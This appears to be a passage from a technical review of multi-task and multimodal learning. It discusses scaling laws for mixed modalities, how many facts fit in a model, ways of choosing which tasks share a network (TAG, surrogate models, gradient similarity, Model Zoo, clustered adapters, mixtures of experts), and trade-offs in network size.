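Images and speech can share a network with text once software has converted them into tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran over 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, or modalities, including text, images, speech, code and molecules. They trained some models on a single modality and others on one of seven pairs, with half the tokens from each modality in the pair.

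For modalities $i$ and $j$ with $D_i$ and $D_j$ tokens, and a model with $N$ parameters, they fitted the loss

$$L(N,D_i,D_j) = \frac{L(N,D_i)+L(N,D_j)}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i+D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}.$$

The first term is the average loss of two separate models. The constant $C_{ij}$ is the greatest possible benefit of training on both modalities. The last two terms are the cost of competition, which falls as the model and the dataset grow. Joint training helps on average when

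$$C_{ij} > \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i+D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}.$$

Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the two sides are equal the competition barrier. It is a curve rather than a single model size, because more data can partly make up for fewer parameters. For speech and text, they calculated that reaching it with the least compute would take a model with 28.35 billion parameters trained on 45.12 billion tokens. They had fitted the law to models with at most 6.7 billion parameters. When they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens, it outperformed the corresponding separate models, as predicted.

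This is good evidence that scale can turn competition into synergy for one pair, but the formula assumes much of the general conclusion. Its competition terms shrink towards zero with scale, so every pair with a positive $C_{ij}$ must eventually benefit. The formula cannot represent a pair that benefits in small models and competes in large ones. It also predicts the average loss over both modalities, so one can get worse while the average improves. The test used more parameters and more data than the fitted models, so it does not isolate the effect of capacity.

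In one training run of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the loss on speech stopped improving for about 15,000 steps. Such pauses were rarer in larger models. Aghajanyan and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity to improve on all modalities at once, though they may simply be easier to train.

Results are less clear-cut in later work on natively multimodal models, which train on several modalities from the start. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews a 2025 study in which Shukor and colleagues trained 457 image-text models. Some used early fusion, in which one network processes image and text tokens together from the first layer. Others processed images separately before combining them with text. The two designs performed similarly in large models, but early fusion performed better in small ones.

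The result is some evidence against competition for shared parameters being the main problem in small models, because if it were, one might expect separate processing to help them most. However, the comparison is between two ways of combining modalities, with no single-modality baseline, and a separate image encoder also takes up parameters that a small model could use elsewhere. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* adds that several studies mix text without images into their image-text pairs. This lowers the share of paired data and increases the total amount of data at the same time, so the effect of pairing remains unclear.

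*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) replaces the single interaction term with a separate coefficient for each modality's effect on each other modality. It also allows unequal shares and repeated data, and gives each modality its own effective capacity. The new law can therefore describe cases where images help text but text hurts images. In the paper's tests, it predicted new cases better than versions with any of these parts removed.

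The kinds of text that help each other most may not be the most similar ones. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) fitted a scaling law to existing language models and found the strongest synergy between code and science and between code and mathematics. Web pages and books are more alike than either pair by the paper's measure, but showed no synergy. The evidence is weak because no one had deliberately varied the models' training mixtures. Two underlying patterns accounted for 95% of the variation in the mixtures, so the fit cannot cleanly separate the effects of eight kinds of text.

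### How many facts fit in a model

Accuracy does not show how much of a model's capacity a task uses. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this more directly by training models on biographies of invented people. Each person has a randomly chosen gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, so no attribute helps to predict another. Specifying all of them takes

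$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits},$$

where the factors are the numbers of possible values. The probabilities that a model gives to the correct values show how many of these bits it has stored.

Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. Their depth and width made little difference. The figure depends on what counts as memory, since *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter for random data. It also depends on training time. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reviews an estimate that memorising the database Wikidata would take about 1 trillion parameters, but notes that the models used for that estimate might have stored more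 with longer training.

Allen-Zhu and Li then added low-value text. One eighth of the tokens described the people whose facts they tested, and the rest described 100 million other people, who each appeared less than once on average. The table shows their results converted to approximate bits per parameter for the tested facts.

| Appearances of each useful fact | Without low-value text | With low-value text |
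|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 300 | | 0.33 |
| 600 | | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 |

The low-value text reduced storage of the useful biographies 20-fold when each appeared 100 times in training, and about 2.6-fold when each appeared 1,000 times. It probably did not do this by filling the model's memory, because the model learned almost nothing about the people in the low-value text, who each appeared rarely. Two other results also suggest that the main problem was slower learning. Putting a special marker before each useful biography shrank the reduction at 100 appearances from 20-fold to twofold without adding capacity, and low-value text that described only 1,000 people over and over did no harm.

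### When web text crowds out facts

Ordinary web text is different because a model can use a lot of capacity to predict it better. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies with web text and trained models of various sizes. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about them when they made up 25% or less of the training data, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, the accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model rose from close to zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share. When the researchers fixed the share of biographies and increased the model size instead, accuracy also jumped from near zero to over 60%.

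A comparison of the bits required with the bits available shows that the facts alone would have fitted easily. If each biography contains about 47.6 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, the two sets require

$$320{,}000 \times 47.6 \approx 15 \text{ million bits}, \qquad 1{,}280{,}000 \times 47.6 \approx 61 \text{ million bits}.$$

At two bits per parameter, the two models can store about 140 million and 820 million bits, so the biographies would take up only 11% and 7% of their capacity. Even at one bit per parameter, the shares would be 22% and 15%.

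The models failed to learn the facts because web text offered a better use of the same capacity. Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack, where each bit of capacity should go where it lowers the total loss most. Let $r$ be the biographies' share of the training data, and $p$ the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Storing one more bit of a fact lowers the total loss by $rp$. Suppose a model that uses $M$ bits for web text has a loss on it of $C + AM^{-\alpha}$. One more bit then lowers the total loss by $(1-r)\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. Learning the facts is worthwhile when

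$$rp > (1-r)\,\alpha A\,M^{-\alpha-1}.$$

All the facts are equally frequent, so they become worth learning at the same model size. Above that size, each additional bit is best used to store facts until the model has learned them all. Storing the smaller set takes 15 million bits, or about 7.6 million more parameters, so the change looks sudden when researchers compare models that differ by tens of millions of parameters. Huang and colleagues' theorem about narrow encoders follows the same logic, with dimensions in place of bits.

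The theory also predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Gu and colleagues estimated $\alpha+1$ to be 1.28 from the loss on web text, and measured 1.15 in an experiment with facts of different frequencies. At 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 times as rare. Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models showed a similar pattern on questions about real people and things, with Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also reports that factual recall improves with model size and with how often a topic occurs.

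Here the harm shrinks as models grow, as expected if tasks compete for capacity, and a model trained on the biographies alone should store them easily. This is some of the clearest evidence for competition in large language models. But the experiments do not fully distinguish a lack of capacity from slow learning. As the biographies' share of the training data fell, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially or faster, which could make facts practically impossible to learn even if the model had room for them. More training did not help within the limits tested. At a 20% share, the 70-million-parameter model had still learned almost nothing after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. In the OLMo experiments, too, small models failed to learn rare tasks that needed little capacity.

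Because of this threshold, removing facts can increase the number a model learns. With all 1.28 million biographies in the mixture, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none. When Gu and colleagues kept a random quarter of them, so that each appeared more often, it learned 23.5% of the full set. Keeping 56% raised this to 39.8%, but at 62.5% each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell to near zero. For real biographies from Wikipedia, adding short summaries of the key facts, without increasing the biographies' total share, raised the number of facts learned up to 20-fold.

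## Choosing which tasks share a network

When Gu and colleagues removed most of the biographies from a language model's training data, the model learned more biographies. Engineers who train one network on many tasks can similarly drop a harmful task, or they can train a separate network for it.

### Measuring every group

The most direct method is to train a network on every possible group of tasks and compare the results. In 2020, Standley and colleagues took this approach to computer vision in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-Task Learning?* They studied which tasks help or hurt one another, then divided the tasks among several networks under a fixed limit on the computation needed to make predictions. According to Kang, they found that many seemingly related tasks hurt each other when trained together.

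An invented example shows how such a budget works. The table gives error rates on three tasks for every possible network.

| Network trained on | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | | |
| B | | 20% | |
| C | | | 15% |
| A and B | 9% | 17% | |
| A and C | 12% | | 14% |
| B and C | | 22% | 16% |
| A, B and C | 11% | 18% | 15% |

Training a separate network for each of three tasks, A, B and C, gives an average error of 15%, and training one network on all three gives 14.7%. With a budget of two networks, training A with B and C by itself gives 13.7%. The best choice is to train one network on A and B and another on A and C, using the second only to predict C. This gives 13.3%, because training on A helps the second network learn C.

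The number of networks to train soon becomes impractical:

| Tasks | Pairs | Possible groups | Ways to divide all tasks into separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 31 | 52 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 | about 52 trillion |

Because $n$ tasks have $2^n-1$ possible groups, researchers try to predict how a group will perform without training a network on it. A simple method is to average a task's results from the two-task networks that pair it with each other member of the group. In the example, the predicted error for task B in the three-task network is 19.5%, while the actual error is 18%.

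### Three ways to predict a good group

**One-step look-ahead.** Fifty and colleagues proposed Task Affinity Grouping, or TAG, in 2021, in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*. It collects scores for all pairs during a single joint training run:

1. Update the shared weights using only the gradient of task $i$.
2. Measure the loss on task $j$ before and after this update, without changing task $j$'s head.
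3. Undo the update and continue ordinary joint training.
4. Repeat this during training and average the scores.

The affinity of task $i$ towards task $j$ at one step is

$$Z_{i\to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(\text{after the update for } i)}{L_j(\text{before})}.$$

A positive score means the update for task $i$ also helped task $j$. In the earlier example with two shared weights, a step of size 0.1 on task 1 raises task 2's loss from 1 to 1.48, so the affinity is −0.48. A step on task 2 raises task 1's loss from 2 to 2.42, so the affinity is −0.21. To score a larger group, one averages the other members' affinities towards each task and then adds up the averages.

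**Surrogate models.** A surrogate model predicts the result of training from the list of tasks alone. Researchers train networks on a number of random groups that include the target task $j$, and then fit a formula such as

$$\text{performance on } j \approx b_j + \sum_{i \in S} c_{ij},$$

where $S$ is the set of partner tasks. Suppose a target has an accuracy of 80% alone, 83% with partners A and B, 79% with A and C, and 78% with B and C. The coefficients are then +2 for A, +1 for B and −3 for C, so C should go elsewhere. Real applications need many more groups than coefficients, because each measured accuracy contains noise.

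This method takes far more training than TAG, but it measures final performance and each partner's effect in the presence of others. Its weakness is that a sum can't represent interactions between partners. If the network learns the same thing from A and B, the second adds little, and the formula will overestimate their joint benefit. *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* also bases its scores on groups larger than pairs.

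**Gradient similarity.** The method that takes the least compute compares the tasks' gradients without taking any trial steps. Khan used it to group tasks for a language model. He added a very small set of trainable weights to the model, trained each task's head for 200 steps, and averaged each task's gradient over 20 or 30 batches. A standard clustering algorithm then grouped tasks whose gradients had high cosine similarity.

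Khan justified this with a proof for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the cosine between two tasks' gradients at the start of training has the same sign as the correlation between their labels. If the tasks also have equal amounts of signal and noise, the size of the cosine ranks task pairs in the same order as the size of the correlation.

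The result can fail when the inputs have different variances. For example, if two inputs have variances of 10 and 1, and the tasks' coefficients are (1, 4) and (1, −4), the tasks' gradients have a cosine of +0.72 even though their labels have a correlation of −0.23. The theorem also doesn't account for task-specific heads. If two tasks have exactly opposite labels, their gradients have a cosine of −1 in this model, but a network with a head for each task could use the same features for both.

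Look-ahead and gradient similarity are closely related. For a small step of size $\eta$, the affinity is approximately

$$Z_{i\to j} \approx \frac{\eta\, g_i\cdot g_j}{L_j}.$$

In the two-weight example, this gives −0.4 and −0.2 instead of −0.48 and −0.21. Both methods measure only immediate effects on the training loss, so they can miss harm that appears only on new data.

### Grouping 244 drug targets

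Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026) ran a large test of these methods in drug discovery. In *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, they predicted which of about 50,000 chemical compounds act on each of 244 proteins, treating each protein as one task. They kept compounds with the same molecular skeleton together when splitting the data, so that the test compounds were not close variants of the training compounds.

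Joint training on all 244 tasks significantly raised the AUC for 137 of them. That count is not corrected for the number of tests, but chance would produce only about a dozen significant results at the usual 5% level. On a second measure, which puts more weight on finding the active compounds, 94 tasks improved significantly.

TAG found no grouping that reliably beat the network trained on all the tasks. Neither did MTG-Net, which learns from trained combinations of tasks to predict how well new ones will do. This is probably largely because each task has little data. The dataset has about 222,000 labels, or roughly 900 per protein, while the encoder has about 16 million weights (32,000 inputs times 500 hidden units). Dividing the tasks into groups would leave each encoder with even fewer labels.

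Millinghoffer and colleagues propose measuring the effect of adding data instead of the effect of a training step. They fit a learning curve to the performance on each target task $i$:

$$\text{performance} = c - \exp\left(b - a_i n_i - a_{i\Sigma}\, n_\Sigma - a_{ij}\, n_j\right).$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of examples of the target, $n_j$ the number of examples of one chosen partner, and $n_\Sigma$ the number of examples of all other tasks. The constant $c$ is the performance with unlimited data. The ratio $a_{ij}/a_i$ is the number of target examples that one partner example is worth, if $c$ stays the same. The coefficients are estimated in stages, first $a_i$ from single-task networks, then $a_{i\Sigma}$ from joint networks, and finally $a_{ij}$ from joint networks that receive extra data for task $j$ alone.

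TAG's scores hardly agreed with these coefficients, although they should if they captured a partner's lasting effect. The rank correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The highest were for the limit $c$ on the second performance measure, and those for $a_{ij}$ were at most 0.06. These low correlations do not show which method is right, because noise in either set of estimates lowers the correlation. Fitting the curves takes much more computation than TAG, and Millinghoffer and colleagues have not yet used the curves to form groups.

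### When the choice of partner hardly matters

Kirchdorfer, Amiri Elyasi and Stuckenschmidt (2026), in *On the Potential of Multi-Task Learning in Predictive Process Monitoring*, found little need to choose which tasks share a network. They used records of business and hospital processes, such as loan applications. Their networks used the first steps of a case to predict the next activity, the time until the next event, and the time remaining until the case ends. They tested every combination of these tasks on nine datasets, with three types of network and 13 ways of balancing the tasks.

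The table compares single-task training with joint training on all three tasks at equal weights, for one type of network. The errors are in days.

| Dataset | Accuracy on next activity | Error on next event time | Error on remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | 68% → 80% | 5.09 → 5.07 | 6.38 → 6.33 |
| Sepsis treatment | 48% → 58% | 1.55 → 1.18 | 19.28 → 18.58 |
| Loan applications | 65% → 79% | 0.58 → 0.59 | 4.66 → 5.21 |

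Sharing a network improved predictions of the next activity on all nine datasets but usually changed the two time predictions little. The gain for the next activity was about the same whether it was trained with one of the time tasks or both.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues attribute the gain to information in the time tasks that helps the encoder follow the progress of a case. Their training curves suggest another explanation. On the two datasets they plotted, the single-task network had a much higher training loss than the joint network. A single-task network with the same encoder can compute everything that the joint network computes for that task, so its training must have stopped at a poor solution. If adding any second task helps the network get past this point, that would explain why the choice of partner did not matter. Better single-task training might also close part of the gap.

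Gradient similarity would have been a poor guide here. In one of the networks, the angle between the gradients for the next activity and the remaining time averaged 106 degrees (a cosine of −0.28), the strongest conflict among the three pairs of tasks. Yet pairing these two tasks also improved predictions of the next activity.

### Harm without incompatible tasks

Whether two tasks should share a network can depend on the amount of training data. In Kang's alloy data, a moderate number of resistivity measurements improved hardness predictions, but a large number made them much worse. Grouping methods assume that two tasks are either compatible or not, so a score measured at one amount of data may lead to the wrong grouping at another.

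Kang also trained an encoder on resistivity alone, froze it, and trained only a new head to predict hardness. This head explained 86.0% of the variance in hardness, compared with 86.8% for the same network trained on hardness from scratch, a difference that is not statistically significant. Because the resistivity data brought no benefit, Kang concludes that the two tasks are independent. But the result also shows that features learned only from resistivity predict hardness well. Incompatible features therefore cannot explain why the jointly trained network did so much worse.

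Changing the training procedure recovered most of the loss on hardness. With milder task weights than in the main comparison, ordinary joint training explained 76.1% of the variance in hardness. PCGrad raised this to 85.5% but lowered the figure for resistivity from 87.4% to 85.2%. In a separate comparison, giving each task its own encoder, with a penalty that kept the encoders similar, raised the variance explained in hardness only from 73.5% to 76.4%. A network trained only on resistivity still predicted it best, explaining 89.7% of the variance.

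Neither of the two other measurements Kang cites is convincing evidence that the tasks do not belong together. A module that learned how strongly each task should influence the others ended up with weights of about 0.006, but the training objective included a penalty that pushed these weights towards zero. The paper's abstract says that the gradients were misaligned by 66 to 75 degrees, but the measured cosines were close to zero, which means angles of about 90 degrees. An angle of 66 degrees would mean that the gradients partially agreed.

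The plasma-monitoring study by Jia and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The ten joint networks that scored best in tuning were all worse than the single-task baseline at predicting disruptions and better at recognising the confinement mode. This pattern was so consistent that a grouping method would probably have given disruption prediction its own network. But when Jia and colleagues trained the joint networks to imitate single-task networks, the ten best all beat the baseline on all four tasks. This method needs ten single-task networks per task during training, but they had already trained these while tuning the baselines, and the finished joint network runs without them.

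### Model Zoo

Instead of looking for the best grouping in advance, one can train many networks on different groups and combine their predictions. Ramesh and Chaudhari designed Model Zoo to do this after their theorem suggested that tasks compete for a single network's capacity. The tasks arrive one at a time, and the method keeps the data of earlier tasks. When a new task arrives, it works as follows:

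1. For each earlier task $i$, calculate the average log-loss $\ell_i$ of the current collection of networks on that task's training data.
2. Draw up to four earlier tasks at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\ell_i}$, so that tasks with a high loss are more likely to return.
3. Train a new joint network on the new task and the tasks drawn.
4. Add this network to the collection and never change it again.

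For each task, Model Zoo averages the predictions of all networks that trained on it. The rule in step 2 relies on chance, rather than on a measure of which tasks suit each other, to give a struggling task better partners in a later round. This does not always work, and accuracy on "Food Container", the task that did best alone, fell in later rounds.

The table compares the final accuracy with that of separate networks and of one joint network trained on all tasks from the start. Split-miniImagenet is a set of 20 tasks made from larger photographs.

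| Tasks | Images per class | Separate networks | One joint network | Model Zoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-CIFAR100 | 100 | 65.34% | 69.05% | 66.80% |
| Coarse-CIFAR100 | 500 | 80.72% | 83.19% | 84.27% |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 100 | 80.04% | 87.93% | 86.27% |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 500 | 91.90% | 95.38% | 94.99% |
| Split-miniImagenet | all | 86.28% | 90.83% | 96.84% |

Model Zoo beat the joint network in two of the five cases. With 100 images per class, it did worse on both sets of tasks, which fits the view that sharing helps most when data are scarce.

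On Coarse-CIFAR100 with 500 images per class, Ramesh and Chaudhari also tried drawing the earlier tasks with equal probabilities. This gave 83.60%, so favouring tasks with a high loss added at most 0.67 points. Even that gain may be chance, since they report no margin of error. The rule also probably had little effect on which tasks were drawn. The networks reached almost zero training error, and if every task's average loss is below 0.05, no task is more than about 5% more likely to be drawn than any other.

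Model Zoo's remaining advantage over the joint network is 0.41 points, and it used far more resources. Its 20 networks have 54.8 million weights in total, about 15 times the 3.6 million that the paper gives for one network. The networks' training groups contain 90 tasks in total, counting repeats, so Model Zoo processes about 4.5 times as much training data as one joint network trained for the same number of passes. It also averages the predictions of about 4.5 networks per task.

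Averaging networks often improves accuracy even without sharing between tasks. In the plasma study, combining ten single-task networks raised the AUC on all four tasks, for instance from 0.9909 to 0.9967 for the confinement mode. Ramesh and Chaudhari therefore compared Model Zoo with an average of 100 single-task networks, allowing one pass through the data per round of training. Model Zoo was still more accurate, scoring 73.67% against 71.46% on Split-CIFAR100 and 81.05% against 67.26% on Split-miniImagenet, so training on several tasks adds something beyond averaging. The comparison doesn't test whether several small groups are better than one large group, which would require comparing Model Zoo with an average of several networks that each trained on all 20 tasks.

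A version with 20 much smaller networks removes the advantage in size, since together they have 2.42 million weights, fewer than the joint network. The small networks beat the joint network only on Split-miniImagenet, where they reached 94.27%, more than three points higher. They reached 73.72% on Coarse-CIFAR100, almost ten points below the joint network, and 92.06% on Split-CIFAR100, about three points below. They also have a simpler design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the weights.

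### Separate adapters for clusters of tasks

Khan's experiments control the total size more strictly. Each adapter adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$ of the fixed language model. An adapter's rank is the number of rows of $A$ and of columns of $B$, and it limits what the adapter can change. Khan compared one shared adapter of rank $r$ with several smaller adapters, one per cluster of tasks, whose ranks add up to $r$.

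The theory behind this test extends the capacity-redundancy inequality. Let $\Delta$ be the redundancy that remains among the tasks' labels for someone who already knows the shared representation, and $\Delta_k$ the same quantity for cluster $k$. Let $\mathrm{TC}_{\text{between}}$ be the redundancy between labels in different clusters. The total predictive information then changes by

$$\underbrace{\Delta - \sum_k \Delta_k}_{\text{less interference}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{TC}_{\text{between}}}_{\text{lost redundancy}}$$

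when clusters replace one shared representation. Clustering helps if this number is positive. The formula is exact only if every representation uses its whole budget of bits to store information about the labels. Otherwise there is a further term for the difference in how much label information the representations contain.

In the earlier example, four yes-or-no tasks form two independent pairs, with identical labels within each pair. A shared representation of two bits can store all the answers, for a total of four bits of predictive information. Two clusters with one bit each do equally well if each contains an identical pair. If each cluster instead contains one task from each pair, it can store only one of its two labels, and the total falls to two bits. This matches the formula, since both bits of redundancy now lie between clusters.

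Clustering never does better than a single shared representation in this example, and it never can if the shared representation is the best possible, because a shared representation can hold the clusters' representations side by side. As long as any randomness in them is independent, this takes no more bits than the clusters use in total and gives each task at least as much information. The formula can therefore be positive only when training has not found the best shared representation. Adapters differ from this ideal case because all the updates in a shared adapter add to the same weights, so a task cannot use only some of them.

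The table shows the average AUC for recognising twelve emotions in short texts. The PCGrad results come from an earlier set of runs, in which the ordinary shared adapter scored about the same as it does here.

| Total rank | One shared adapter | Clusters by gradient similarity | One shared adapter with PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.744 | | 0.903 |
| 8 | 0.708 | 0.821 | 0.904 |
| 12 | 0.738 | 0.805 | |
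| 16 | 0.734 | 0.804 | |
| 32 | 0.682 | 0.813 | |

Clustering gave a large gain at every rank where Khan could test it, but which emotions shared a cluster mattered little. At rank 8, random clusters averaged an AUC of 0.800, and 9% of them did at least as well as the clusters based on gradients. At rank 12, in the earlier runs, random clusters reached 0.824 and gradient-based ones 0.827. The number of clusters had a larger effect. With Khan's usual clustering algorithm at rank 8, the AUC was 0.695 for two clusters and 0.813 for six.

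PCGrad raised the AUC far more than clustering did, even with a single adapter of rank 4. That adapter was evidently large enough for all twelve tasks, so ordinary joint training did poorly because of the training procedure, not a lack of capacity. Clustering may have helped mainly because each adapter had fewer tasks to balance.

On eight more varied language tasks, clustering had a smaller effect. At a total rank of 8, the average score was 0.712 with a shared adapter, 0.723 with clusters and 0.720 with an adapter for each task. At rank 32, separate adapters did best, at 0.727.

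### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts lets the network choose which weights to use for each input. It replaces a layer with several parallel versions, the experts, and a small router decides how much each one contributes:

$$z = \sum_{e} p_e(x,t)\, f_e(x).$$

Here $f_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$, and $p_e$ is the weight the router assigns to it based on the input $x$ and sometimes the task $t$. The router usually selects only a few experts. If two of a layer's eight experts are active, the layer uses a quarter of its parameters for any one input.

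Conflicting tasks can use different experts, and related tasks can share them. In terms of Khan's theory, the available capacity can depend on the task. The router also has to learn which tasks to keep apart, with no more information than is available to the other grouping methods.

Khan's clustered adapters are a simple form of this idea, with one expert per cluster and a fixed assignment of tasks. Total rank is the same in both arms, so the experiment is a controlled test of dividing capacity. Random clusters also gave good results, which is why a test of a router should compare it with random assignment. If random assignment works equally well, the benefit comes from the separate weights and not from the router's choices.

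Researchers do not always make even the basic comparison with single-task networks. For example, according to a survey by Kirchdorfer and colleagues, a 2024 mixture-of-experts model for monitoring manufacturing processes was not compared with single-task baselines. A fair test also needs two ordinary joint networks, one with the same computation per input and one with the same total number of weights.

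### Enlarging the shared network instead

An engineer who can add more weights can also use them to build one larger network for all tasks. Suppose 20 tasks share a network in which each layer has width $w$ and therefore about $w^2$ weights. The table compares ways to enlarge this network.

| Design | Weights | Computation for one task | Computation for all tasks on one input | Tasks that train each encoder |
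|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network of width $w$ | 1× | 1× | 1× | 20 |
| Four groups of five tasks | 4× | 1× | 4× | 5 |
| One network of width $2w$ | 4× | 4× | 4× | 20 |
| One network of width $4w$ | 16× | 16× | 16× | 20 |
| Twenty separate networks | 20× | 1× | 20× | 1 |

Four networks, one for each group of tasks, need as much computation as a single network of twice the width with the same total number of weights when every input requires all 20 predictions. When each input requires only one prediction, the four networks need a quarter of the computation, because only one of them has to run. Mixtures of experts are designed to give the same saving without a fixed division of tasks. Clustered adapters take up little memory, but the whole language model has to process a text once for each cluster, or six times to predict all twelve emotions.

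A network of width $4w$ can hold all four group networks side by side, so its capacity term cannot be larger than theirs. A network of width $2w$ may not have room for all four. Separate networks save weights by leaving out all connections between groups, which helps if those connections would be useless.

Dividing tasks into groups leaves each encoder with data from fewer tasks. In the earlier linear example with 1,000 inputs, five features and 100 tasks, each task's share of the weights to learn was 55. With four groups of 25 tasks, each group with its own five features, the share rises to 205. With one 20-feature encoder for all tasks, the share is similar, at 220, but the encoder can also use features that tasks in different groups have in common. Dividing the tasks therefore brings little statistical benefit in this model if training finds the best weights.

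In real networks, the effects of size and training procedure are hard to separate. Kirchdorfer and colleagues reduced one of their encoders from three convolutional layers to one. Equal task weights did about as well as the best balancing method in the larger network but were among the worst choices in the smaller one. On one difficult dataset, weighting each task by the inverse of its loss raised the small network's accuracy on the next activity from 39% to 45%, and cut its error on the remaining time from 15.9 to 12.3 days and on the next event time from 2.6 to 1.6 days. Since all three tasks improved in a network of the same size, limited capacity did not make the poor results with equal weights unavoidable. Either a larger encoder or better weights avoided the problem, and better weights add no computation when the network is in use.

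The computing power available to run the network can determine whether tasks should share one. On the Chinese fusion device, the control system needs all four predictions for the same moment but has limited computing power to spare. Separate networks or a much larger joint network would slow it down. Jia and colleagues therefore put the extra computation into training and kept one network for all four tasks.
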